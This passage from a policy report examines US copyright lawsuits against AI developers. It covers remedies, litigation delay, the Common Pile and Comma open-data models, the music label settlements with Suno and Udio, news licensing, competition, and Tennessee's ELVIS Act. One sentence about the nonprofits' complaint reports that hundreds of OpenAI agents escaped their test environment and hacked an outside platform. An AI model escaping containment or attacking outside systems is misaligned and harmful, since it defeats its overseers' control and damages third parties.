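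The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has made American companies delete models, though for reasons other than copyright. In 2021 it settled with the photo app Everalbum, which it said had misled users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the algorithms it had developed with those users' photos. The Commission asked for deletion largely because it wanted to stop a practice and had no interest in a share of the revenue.

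### Why plaintiffs take the money

Copyright owners mostly make their money by licensing their work. Destroying a model earns them nothing, and the developer can train another on text from someone else. So an injunction is most useful to an owner as a threat that raises the price of a deal.

The legal rules also favour damages over an injunction. Copyright owners can get statutory damages without proving any loss, but to get an injunction they must prove that money is not enough. Their best argument on fair use weakens that proof. To win the fourth factor, they try to show that a working market in AI licences exists and that the developer avoided it. Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, told Stein that such licences are workable. A judge who accepts this has good reason to conclude that money would repair the harm.

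In a class action, the lawyers' fees also come from the fund, and hundreds of thousands of owners can agree to divide a sum even if they agree on little else. A few would rather see the models gone, as one class member in *Bartz* requested. To pursue that, they would have to opt out and pay for their own suit, which would face every obstacle described above.

The main exception would be an owner that refuses to license at any price. It could plausibly argue that money would be inadequate compensation, and it might get a court order protecting its own works. For a frontier developer, that would mean leaving one publisher's works out of the next training run. The burden would be far greater if many large owners refused at once, or if the order covered models already on sale.

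### Courts against release schedules

The strongest general argument against relying on these lawsuits to regulate AI is that courts are slow. The Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that delay changes the outcome, because developers raise and spend so much while the cases are pending that a judge can hardly rule against them. He notes that the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank 25th in the world as a country's GDP, near Sweden's. In the first months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion, while the Times case went from docket entry 1,082 to entry 1,266.

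He expects the Supreme Court to stay out for as long as it can. He also admits he hopes training turns out to be fair use, so the process he is complaining about has favoured his own side.

Revenue indicates how much an adverse ruling would hurt, and model releases indicate whether the product in dispute still matters when the court rules.

| Case | Filed | First fair use ruling against or for the developer | Wait | Developer's models at filing and at ruling |
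|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | May 2020 | February 2025 | 4 years 9 months | Company closed in January 2021 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | July 2023 | June 2025 | Nearly 2 years | Llama 1, then Llama 4 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | August 2024 | June 2025 | 10 months | Claude 3.5, then Claude 4 |
| Authors Guild v. OpenAI | September 2023 | None by early December 2026 | Over 3 years so far | GPT-4, then GPT-5 and its successors |

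The Times got its hundred examples by prompting GPT-4. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in April 2025, the same month the New York cases were combined and more than a year before anyone asked Stein for judgment. An order to destroy GPT-4 would now do OpenAI very little harm. The Times's request would also cover later models if they were trained on its articles, but someone would have to prove that for each one.

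The Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's ruling 19 months after he issued it, so if Stein rules early in 2027, an appeal that takes as long would end in late 2028.

*Bartz* doesn't fit the pattern of long timelines. Alsup ruled on fair use in ten months, about one model generation, and the parties settled within weeks of his ruling on the class. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that long timelines are not inherent and that judges have tools to shorten them. Alsup used several, ruling on fair use early, setting a trial date and refusing to wait for an appeal. The delay seems to come partly from how judges manage cases, which legislators or judges could fix.

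The comparison also leaves out what developers do before any ruling. Anthropic began buying books before the authors sued, because its staff saw the risk. Fear of a ruling, even a distant one, can change how a company gets its data, which is cheap to change, but it seems much less likely to change whether the company trains its next model.

Plaintiffs have kept filing suits despite the slow litigation. Maps of the litigation showed 65 copyright suits against AI companies in December 2025 and 139 at the end of August 2026, an increase of eight or nine a month. Wilf-Townsend cites a count of 105 between those dates. Plaintiffs filed another eight in November (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*), so the pace looks steady. Each new suit adds to what developers may eventually owe and to the number of people who want developers to remain able to pay.

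### A suit that asks for a halt

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. No copyright plaintiff has won such an order. None of the defendants had filed a response by the following day.

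Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rests on unfair competition law, not on who owns the training data. It opens with an account of hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment in July and hacking an outside platform, then quotes the defendants' leaders on the risk of catastrophe. It also cites an amended share prospectus in which Anthropic told investors, two days before the suit, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices they call unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

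California's unusually broad unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue over business practices that break some other law or are merely unfair. It offers injunctions and the return of money wrongly taken, but no damages. The nonprofits therefore have no large payout to settle for, so their case is unlikely to end in the kind of settlement that usually resolves copyright cases.

The nonprofits have a much weaker legal position than an author. An author with a registered copyright in a copied book has a clear right and a statute that mentions destruction. The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property, a requirement California voters added in 2004. A 2023 decision by the state's Supreme Court helps them by letting an organisation count as a loss the staff time it diverted to fighting the practice.

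They must then persuade a judge to decide the question at all. California courts sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and deciding whether five companies may keep building frontier AI would mean making very complex economic policy. Swenson notes that Democrats have just won control of Congress and stress the need to regulate AI, which would make it easier for a judge to leave the matter to legislators.

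Wilf-Townsend's point about reliance applies even more strongly here, because a halt would threaten the whole investment, while a copyright ruling might only make it more expensive. If the case moved at *Kadrey*'s pace, a first ruling on the merits would come around October 2028. Courts can act faster through a preliminary injunction, and Anthropic won one in 2026 against the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. But that order protected a company from a sudden change, whereas the nonprofits want a judge to impose such a change on five companies at once. They would have to show before any trial that they are likely to win.

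## Models trained only on open text: what a strict rule would cost

No court or legislature has made a frontier developer train without unlicensed works, but some researchers have done so voluntarily. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text, and trained two language models on nothing else. Their results give a rough idea of what developers would lose under a strict copyright rule.

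### Building the Common Pile

The team accepted public-domain text and text under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This ruled out Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The team also left out text written by other language models, because it is unsettled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be openly licensed.

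The 30 sources include research papers, government documents, court decisions, patents, Wikipedia, and books published before 1929. For web pages, the team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of the web, for Creative Commons notices. This search also kept pages that credited a Creative Commons photo but were otherwise unlicensed, so the team checked the 1,000 sites with the most text by hand. People also repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give, which the paper calls "license laundering". The team therefore left out sources whose licence labels it did not trust, including an existing collection of YouTube transcripts.

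The raw collection is 7.6 terabytes, of which 4.8 are computer code and 1.0 is patents. Filtering left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This set is small, since training sets typically have 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

The team therefore had to reuse text. To train Comma v0.1-1T, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens, it went through its best sources six times and used only a quarter of the patents. For Comma v0.1-2T, it went through the same mixture twice.

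### How good the Comma models were

Kandpal and colleagues mainly compared Comma with models of the same size trained on as many tokens of unlicensed text. They added Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model with a much larger training budget, as an upper bound. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | HumanEval (coding) | Average of 11 tests |
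|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma 1T had the best average of the six models with a one-trillion-token budget, and Comma 2T came second of four. Llama 1 is the comparison most relevant to the lawsuits, because Meta trained it partly on Books3, a collection of pirated books.

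But two of the eleven tests are coding tests, which raise Comma's averages relative to Llama's. Comma did very well on them because programmers publish so much code under open licences. On the other nine, Llama 1 averages 59.9 to Comma 1T's 58.9, and Llama 2 averages 62.1 to Comma 2T's 60.6.

Comma was weakest on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an ordinary scene continues. Scores on HellaSwag depend heavily on training text such as tutorials, personal blogs, and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile has little of. Comma was strong on science questions, probably because the Common Pile includes more than six million open-access papers from a single source, about 1.5 million of them in biology. So a strict copyright rule would remove a lot of harmless writing and leave much of the technical literature, the opposite of what someone worried about dangerous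 capabilities would want.

The Comma models, released in 2025, were far from the frontier and roughly matched models of their size from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, also far from the frontier, solved 94.5% of HumanEval problems within ten tries, while Comma 2T solved 44.2%. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of licensing, because Qwen3 was also trained on 18 times as many tokens.

In a smaller experiment, the team isolated the effect of the training data by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Comma data averaged 40.8, and the one trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7. In the blog post *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the project, attributes the difference to FineWeb's makers having started with far more text, which let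 them discard more of it.

### Larger models under looser rules

The next models trained on the Common Pile were no larger than the 7-billion-parameter Comma models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters and scores below the Comma models. Larger projects have mostly relaxed the open-text rule.

The biggest project to train only on open text is Apertus, a Swiss public project with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained both models further and added images and audio. Apertus applies opt-outs retroactively, so if a website blocks AI crawlers this year, the team also removes copies of its pages collected in earlier years.

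The Apertus team says it excludes restrictively licensed material, but about two-thirds of the text in the main training stages of version 1.5 comes from two collections of ordinary web pages. Kandpal and colleagues point out that an open licence on such a collection does not cover the individual pages in it. Apertus is therefore mostly a test of a rule that lets developers use text unless its owner objects, whereas the Common Pile tests a rule that requires the owner's consent.

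How much data a rule removes depends heavily on how it treats websites with no recorded preference. For one large image-and-text collection, the Apertus team considered keeping only images from websites whose crawler rules it had on file, which would have discarded about 96% of the collection. Removing only images from sites known to have opted out discarded about 2%.

Honouring opt-outs seems to hurt model performance very little. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with and one without the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. The unfiltered model averaged 42.5 on general knowledge tests and the filtered one 42.8. Also removing 1,158 news publishers barely changed the score (42.6), partly because other sites republish the same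 articles.

The small models tested showed losses on medical questions and on facts from tables and lists. Models of that size forget most rare facts whatever they train on, so a frontier model might lose more.

Some projects are stricter than the Common Pile. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch dataset that also excludes share-alike licences, which require people who adapt a work to release the result on the same terms. Under that rule, Comma would lose Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, which make up about 22% of its training tokens. Collections in other languages add some text, such as the 154 billion German tokens gathered in *The German Commons* (2025).

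Frontier developers have not followed the example of these projects. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that most large-scale training still uses mass-collected text with little regard for licences. Its survey found that 31% of AI practitioners but 4% of the public favoured using copyrighted material without consent.

### What books were worth to Meta

Meta tested how training on books affected its Llama models, and the *Kadrey* lawsuit made some of the results public. In one experiment, adding science, technology and fiction books to the training data raised Llama's score by 4.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Adding only the fiction raised it by 6%. Gains on SIQA, a test about social situations, reached 5.5%. Oddly, fiction alone did better than the full mixture, so small differences between these figures probably don't mean much.

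Books help a model learn to keep track of long passages because they are long, consistent and well written, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Ordinary web pages can't easily match them. One Meta employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and Meta's staff wanted many more. According to the authors' lawyers in *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta lamented having collected only 5% of the world's books from one pirate archive.

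One author's books add almost nothing to a model's performance by comparison. Meta had copied more than 650 files of the plaintiffs' books among tens of millions of pirated works, fewer than one in 15,000. Its expert witness estimated that a single book changed Llama's performance by less than 0.06%, which is indistinguishable from noise. A model can learn how long stories hold together from any competent novel, so other novels make up for a missing one.

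A model does learn about a book by training on it. *Cloze Encounters* tested this by removing a name from a passage and asking models to fill it in, comparing books in Books3 with books that were not. The effect of inclusion was larger for obscure titles, which have fewer reviews and summaries online. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the test does not measure performance in any sense people should care about. That seems right for the average user, but a scholar who studies an obscure novelist might disagree.

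This leaves authors in a poor bargaining position. Meta loses nothing if one author refuses, but its models would score several points lower on some tests if all authors refused. The court noted that no organisation licenses AI training rights for authors collectively. Publishers often lack those rights or hold them only in some regions.

Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. But *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (The Atlantic, 2025) reports that staff found licensing slow and expensive. An engineering director also warned that if Meta licensed "one single book", it could no longer rely on its fair use strategy, so the uncertain law gave Meta a reason not to pay.

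The authors' lawyers were also in an awkward position, because they needed to show both that the books Meta used were valuable and that pirating them was unnecessary. They pointed out that Meta had built "non-LibGen" models from other material, and said the pirated books had made its models only marginally better.

### Replacing the missing text

Developers have several substitutes that did not exist, or hardly mattered, when Anthropic started downloading books in 2021.

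*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combined openly licensed and low-risk text with a large amount of text written by models, 211 billion tokens in all. Models with 1.7 billion parameters did clearly better when trained on this mixture than on the Comma data, and they caught up with models trained on an education-focused version of FineWeb. The best unlicensed dataset still gave better results. The models that wrote the synthetic text only had to have open licences, so they may have learned from unlicensed books. Anyone writing a strict rule would have to decide whether that matters, and if it does, much of the mixture's advantage could disappear.

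Reinforcement learning needs even less text. Developers build an environment, such as a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. Apertus 1.5 used this method along with others, and its smaller model scores up to 20 points higher on mathematical reasoning when it thinks before answering. Copyright places few limits on using the solutions, since the model produces them itself. But the method needs a model that can already read and reason a little, and so far models have gained that ability from pretraining on human text.

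User data is another source. People who chat with a model generally own what they type, and a company's terms of service can license it for training. This favours the companies with the most users. Some of the data still raises copyright problems, because users paste in articles and code that belong to others.

Buying and scanning books is the easiest substitute under Alsup's ruling, but a strict rule would prohibit it first, because buying a book doesn't give the buyer a licence to reproduce it.

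### What data costs next to compute

Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. No university project could afford that, but it is small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing power.

The $100 million Meta might have spent on books was about a third of one percent of the roughly $28 billion it spent on capital projects in 2023. If Anthropic had paid its settlement price of about $3,100 for each of the seven million books it downloaded, it would have paid around $22 billion. It has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, more than 35 times that amount.

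These comparisons use prices that authors accepted when the alternative was a risky trial, but if every owner could refuse, some would ask for far more. Finding millions of owners would take years whatever the price. A strict rule would therefore hurt frontier developers more through delay and missing text than through expense.

### Do the lawsuits slow AI down?

Some people in the AI safety community think copyright suits barely affect how soon very capable AI arrives, and might even bring it slightly closer by pushing developers towards simulated data. They think training on a somewhat smaller dataset adds only a few hours of training. Their favourite precedent is Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and beat the earlier program 100 games to none.

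Go is a favorable case for learning without human examples, because its rules determine exactly who won. Mathematics and programming are similar, and models have improved at them very quickly without new human text. Essays, diagnoses and legal advice are much harder to score automatically, and models still learn what good ones look like mainly from human writing. The Comma results also suggest that good text is scarce. The larger run had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and research the team cites suggests that this much repetition brings diminishing returns.

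The disagreement is mostly about how much text the law removes. Fan and colleagues' 8% cut supports the view that the suits hardly matter. A rule requiring permission would remove far more, since the filtered Common Pile holds about 1% as many tokens as Qwen3 8B trained on. No experiment has tested a cut that deep at frontier scale. Such a rule would probably delay frontier models noticeably, and it would have delayed them far more in 2021, before the substitutes worked. But none of the court rulings comes close to imposing it, so the suits have probably delayed frontier developers very little.

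According to EleutherAI, copyright lawsuits have made developers much more secretive about their training data but have not meaningfully changed where they get it. Researchers at some companies told the group that they could not publish their work on data because of litigation. EleutherAI also notes that leading developers warn about their models' knowledge of weapons but do not disclose how they filter such material out of the training data. This matters for safety because outside auditors would need that information to check whether the filtering works, and a developer facing copyright claims has a strong reason to withhold it.

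## Music, film and news: how lawsuits became licences

No court has required AI companies to get permission before using copyrighted work, but in some industries copyright owners are obtaining that rule by contract, one company at a time. The record labels have gone furthest. They sued two music start-ups in 2024, and in September 2026 one of the two withdrew every model it had released, although no judge had ordered it to.

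### Three labels and two start-ups

Suno and Udio turn a typed description into a finished song with vocals. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both for copying recordings to train their models. Suno has acknowledged in court that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). The labels also tested the products, and a prompt for 1950s rock and roll with a "singer guitarist" produced 29 Suno tracks that they thought evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

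Warner has since settled with both start-ups, Universal with one and Sony with neither.

| Label | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled October 2025 | Two suits pending |
| Warner | Settled November 2025 | Settled November 2025 |
| Sony | Two suits pending | Two suits pending |

Universal and Sony's original case against Suno covers 560 recordings, so a jury could award at most $84 million. Suno refused to identify the recordings it had trained on. The labels' lawyers searched the training data themselves and found millions of the labels' recordings, Music Business Worldwide reported. The labels tried to add about 61,000 of these to the case, but the judge said those recordings belonged in a separate case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

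The labels' second suit against Suno covers 60,202 recordings. The theoretical maximum award is just over $9 billion, according to Boles's *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* (2026), while Suno's investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June. The ordinary minimum award would be $45 million, less than two months of Suno's revenue. Suno has asked the court to pause this suit until it rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Sony's second suit against Udio covers another 30,117 recordings.

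These cases may produce the first good evidence on market dilution, a theory that Judge Chhabria expected to win many fair use cases for copyright holders. Streaming services divide a pool of subscription money according to what people play, so each play of an AI song can reduce what human musicians earn. The streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that AI tracks made up about 44% of its daily uploads. That figure doesn't show how often people play those tracks, however, and a Universal executive told investors in March that the company saw no sign of AI dilution materially hurting its revenue.

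Suno argues that dilution can't hurt the labels, because their contracts with streaming services guarantee minimum payments and keep AI songs out of the royalty pool. It wants Apple to testify about those contracts. Apple objected to testifying and said that its own pool does not currently exclude AI songs, which undercuts Suno's argument.

Settling with every major label would not end Suno's legal trouble. In July 2026 it lost a case in Munich to GEMA, the German society that collects music royalties. The publisher Round Hill is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and has said it does not intend to settle.

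### What the start-ups had to change

Udio accepted the tighter terms. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that the two companies would build a new service trained only on authorized and licensed music. Udio also stopped letting users download the songs they make. Universal calls for this "walled garden", which keeps AI songs on the platform that made them, so that they don't compete on Spotify. Users of the planned service will reportedly have to pick an artist who has opted in, and the rights holders will own the result.

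Suno agreed with Warner to replace its models with licensed ones, stop free users from downloading songs and cap downloads for paying users, according to the announcement on Barchart. It launched the replacement, v6, and retired the older models on September 9, 2026. Jack Brody, its product chief, told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 from scratch without any data from Universal or Sony (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026).

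This is the clearest case so far of a copyright suit taking AI models off the market. Suno does not seem to have lost any capability as a result. The company calls v6 its best model, and Brody credits the improvement mostly to research and only partly to data. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody outside the company has the information to check.

Suno's v6 may also not be fully independent of the older models. Suno generates two versions of each song, records which one the user prefers, and used those preferences to develop v6. Users were choosing between songs made by the older models, so v6 may have learned something indirectly from the disputed recordings. Universal and Sony argue in their new suit that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

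Frontier developers have much less reason to accept terms like these, because a general-purpose model could lose most song lyrics without its users noticing, while a music generator needs recordings. In August 2026 the publishing arms of Sony and Warner sued Anthropic over lyrics, complaining that it treated its $1.5 billion payout for pirated books as "just the cost of doing business" (Fortune, 2026).

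Nearly all the terms in the music deals protect somebody's revenue. The exception is the audio watermarking Suno has promised, which could also help people recognize synthetic recordings.

### Who gets the music money

Universal's artists and songwriters can opt in to Udio's new service and earn money from both the training and the outputs, Music Connection reported. Warner promised its artists control over whether new AI-generated music uses their names, voices or compositions. Training seems to work differently at Warner, because Brody said the label itself worked out which music to hand over. A Warner artist might be able to keep their voice out of a remix tool while the label licenses their recordings to train the model behind it.

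Suno gives its partners a portion of its revenue, and the partners decide how to distribute it. Warner's chief executive told staff that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Nobody has published the percentages, and Suno declined to disclose them to Axios (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

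Even a generous percentage might not reach many artists as cash. Labels usually pay artists an advance and keep their royalties until they have recovered it. When Universal settled with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition asked whether the settlement money would go to artists or towards their unrecovered advances, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. If Universal applied the money to those advances, it would keep the cash.

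Session musicians, who play on recordings without being the named artist, are in a worse position. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the labels licensed members' recordings to Suno and Udio, paid the musicians nothing and would not say which recordings they had licensed. The union relies on a clause in its contract with the labels that requires payment and notice when they put a recording to a "new use". Versions of that clause go back to the 1940s.

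Universal argues that the clause applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate for the new use. Warner accused the union of using the court to gain an advantage in bargaining, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026). AI is the central issue in the two sides' negotiations over their next contract, so the musicians may well get a share through bargaining even if they lose the suit.

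The labels told the court in 2024 that AI songs would dilute artists' royalties. They have since licensed some of the companies they were suing and now earn money from AI songs whether or not their artists do, so an artist worried about competition from AI can no longer assume that the label shares the concern.

### Disney sues one company and joins another

Disney and Universal Pictures sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, alleging that it reproduced characters from Marvel, Star Wars and other franchises. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September, and the court combined the two cases. These studios are separate companies from the Universal and Warner record labels. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* did not list the Midjourney case among those expected to reach a fair use ruling next.

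Six months after suing Midjourney, Disney agreed to license many of the same characters for use in OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The three-year licence would let users put more than 200 animated, masked or non-human characters into short videos, but it excluded actors' faces and voices (OpenAI, 2025).

Unusually for a licensor, Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI, its licensee, and become a major customer. It would also have received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. The deal involved no cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney would effectively have accepted a stake in OpenAI as payment for the use of its characters, including Mickey Mouse.

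OpenAI also committed to age-appropriate policies and to controls against illegal or harmful content. Of all these deals, this one came closest to the concerns of safety-focused regulation. But the announcement called the controls only "reasonable" and "robust", without defining them or naming anyone to check them.

OpenAI's deal with Disney never took effect. When the companies announced it, Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, quoted an expert who thought OpenAI had made itself "indispensable". On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora. The companies had not finalized the deal and no money had changed hands, according to *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

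OpenAI was cutting "side projects" that used a lot of computing power, and it has since considered bringing Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. Scarce computing power therefore took Sora off the market within four months of a deal that was supposed to make it acceptable to Hollywood. The lawsuits against Midjourney had not taken it off the market in their first six months.

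### News publishers sue and sell

News publishers often sue one AI company while licensing their articles to another. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and reported spending $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024. In May 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon, both for training and for summaries in products such as the Alexa assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year.

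News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, chose to license its journalism to OpenAI. The Journal reported in May 2024 that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. OpenAI may display material from News Corp's papers in its answers and use it to improve its products. Five months later, two News Corp companies sued the AI search company Perplexity, and The New York Times sued it in December 2025.

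A publisher that sells Amazon a licence can also use it in court as evidence of the market that OpenAI bypassed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the lawsuits are probably "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". The publishers' behaviour fits that description fairly well, although the Times has now spent three years and a great deal of money on its lawsuit.

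News also suits licensing better than books do. A developer needs to buy a novel only once, but it needs new articles to answer questions about current events, so a news publisher can charge every year.

Reporters have little claim on these licence fees. US law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write on the job, so a newspaper owes them a share only if a union contract or the paper's policy provides one. Freelancers' claims depend on which rights they signed away.

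### Can only rich developers afford licences?

EFF put the market for training-data licences at $2.5 billion, including OpenAI's and Google's deals with publishers and Reddit. It worries that the lawsuits will decide whether only companies with "deep pockets" can shape AI.

In *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Carrier and Slater (2025) explain how that could happen. Before a developer can pay for a work, it has to find the owner, and there is no complete register of owners. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and readers who comment on newspaper articles own their comments. A large company can afford to search. It may also need fewer licences, because Meta's and Google's terms of service let them train on what their users post. Google has already scanned 40 million books.

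Carrier and Slater add that the fees would mostly go to a few large owners, since Universal Music alone holds publishing rights to over five million songs. They calculate that individuals would receive little. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image generator became popular, and it had trained on more than two billion images, so liquidating the entire company would have funded a single payment of about 50 cents per image.

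Rights holders reply that voluntary licensing already works. Keith Kupferschmid, who runs the Copyright Alliance, said the Anthropic settlement proved that AI companies can pay "without it undermining their ability to continue to innovate and compete". The music deals support his claim better, because Suno and Udio are start-ups. Warner also lists the start-ups Klay and Stability among its AI partners.

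Suno licensed music only after building its business, so it could offer Warner a share of revenue from millions of users it had attracted with models trained on unlicensed music. A new company that licensed its music from the start would have no such revenue to share. A licence that charged only a percentage of future income would mostly remove this disadvantage, but a large minimum fee would restore it. The terms of Suno's deal with Warner are secret.

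Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, argue that unclear law already favours companies with large legal teams, and that exclusive deals prevent everyone else from using the material. A small developer might prefer a clear duty to pay modest fees over several more years of not knowing whether it owes billions.

Licences probably have little effect on competition between frontier developers, because computing power costs so much more. They would be a heavier burden for universities and developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. For open models, the main obstacle may be the licence conditions rather than the price. Suno's and Udio's deals require them to control what users do with the songs, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't cap song downloads or stop people from removing a filter. A label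 that insisted on those conditions would exclude open models even if it offered its catalogue for free.

The dispute would be much easier to settle if the contracts were public. It would help to know how many are exclusive, whether a university could license the same catalogue at a price in proportion to its budget, and whether companies that license everything before launch survive. Suno's demand for Apple's contracts could reveal some of this. Suno accuses the major labels of using their catalogues to force anti-AI terms on streaming platforms, and points out that Universal pulled its music from TikTok in 2024 in a dispute partly about AI. If a court agreed with Suno, Carrier and Slater's fears about large copyright owners would look much better founded.

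### Fewer developers and safety rules

If licensing did reduce the number of developers, a safety regulator would have fewer companies to inspect. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Because very few companies make advanced AI chips, governments can find out who is buying them and restrict sales.

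Wilf-Townsend's point about judges and invested money suggests that a regulator would face the same pressure. Concentrating the industry's investment in two or three companies would therefore make each of them harder to fine or shut down.

Carrier and Slater also warn that copyright owners might not bother to license uses that bring in little money, such as researchers training models to study AI itself. Without those models, fewer people could check a large developer's claims about its own systems.

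Licences also do little about developers abroad. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese video company Minimax in September 2025 and had trouble even serving it with court papers. A regulator hoping that copyright would reduce the number of developers could end up with fewer American ones to inspect and just as many foreign ones.

The effect of licensing on safety depends mainly on whether the regulator can inspect companies itself. If testing is mandatory, having fewer companies at the frontier would make the regulator's job easier. Otherwise the public depends on outside researchers, whom licence terms are most likely to exclude. Licence fees are unlikely to drive many companies away from the frontier, so a loss of outside scrutiny seems more likely than a smaller field.

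## Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the federal NO FAKES bill

A record label can license its recordings to an AI company, but copyright gives neither the label nor the singer any control over a new recording that merely sounds like the singer. Tennessee filled part of that gap in March 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. Since 2023, a group of US senators has been trying to pass the NO FAKES Act, a national law on digital replicas. Its supporters range from actors' unions to TikTok. The bill would impose very few requirements on the companies that build frontier models.

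### What Tennessee added

Since 1984 Tennessee had protected people's names, photographs and likenesses, mainly against use in advertising. The ELVIS Act added voices, including simulated ones. It also lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without permission, even if nobody is selling anything. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

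The clause that matters most to AI companies makes a company liable for distributing an algorithm, software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. This clearly covers a website selling a clone of Johnny Cash's voice, but probably not a general-purpose model that can imitate Cash among thousands of other things. A music generator that many customers use for imitations is a harder case, and only a court can settle how much imitation makes that its primary purpose.

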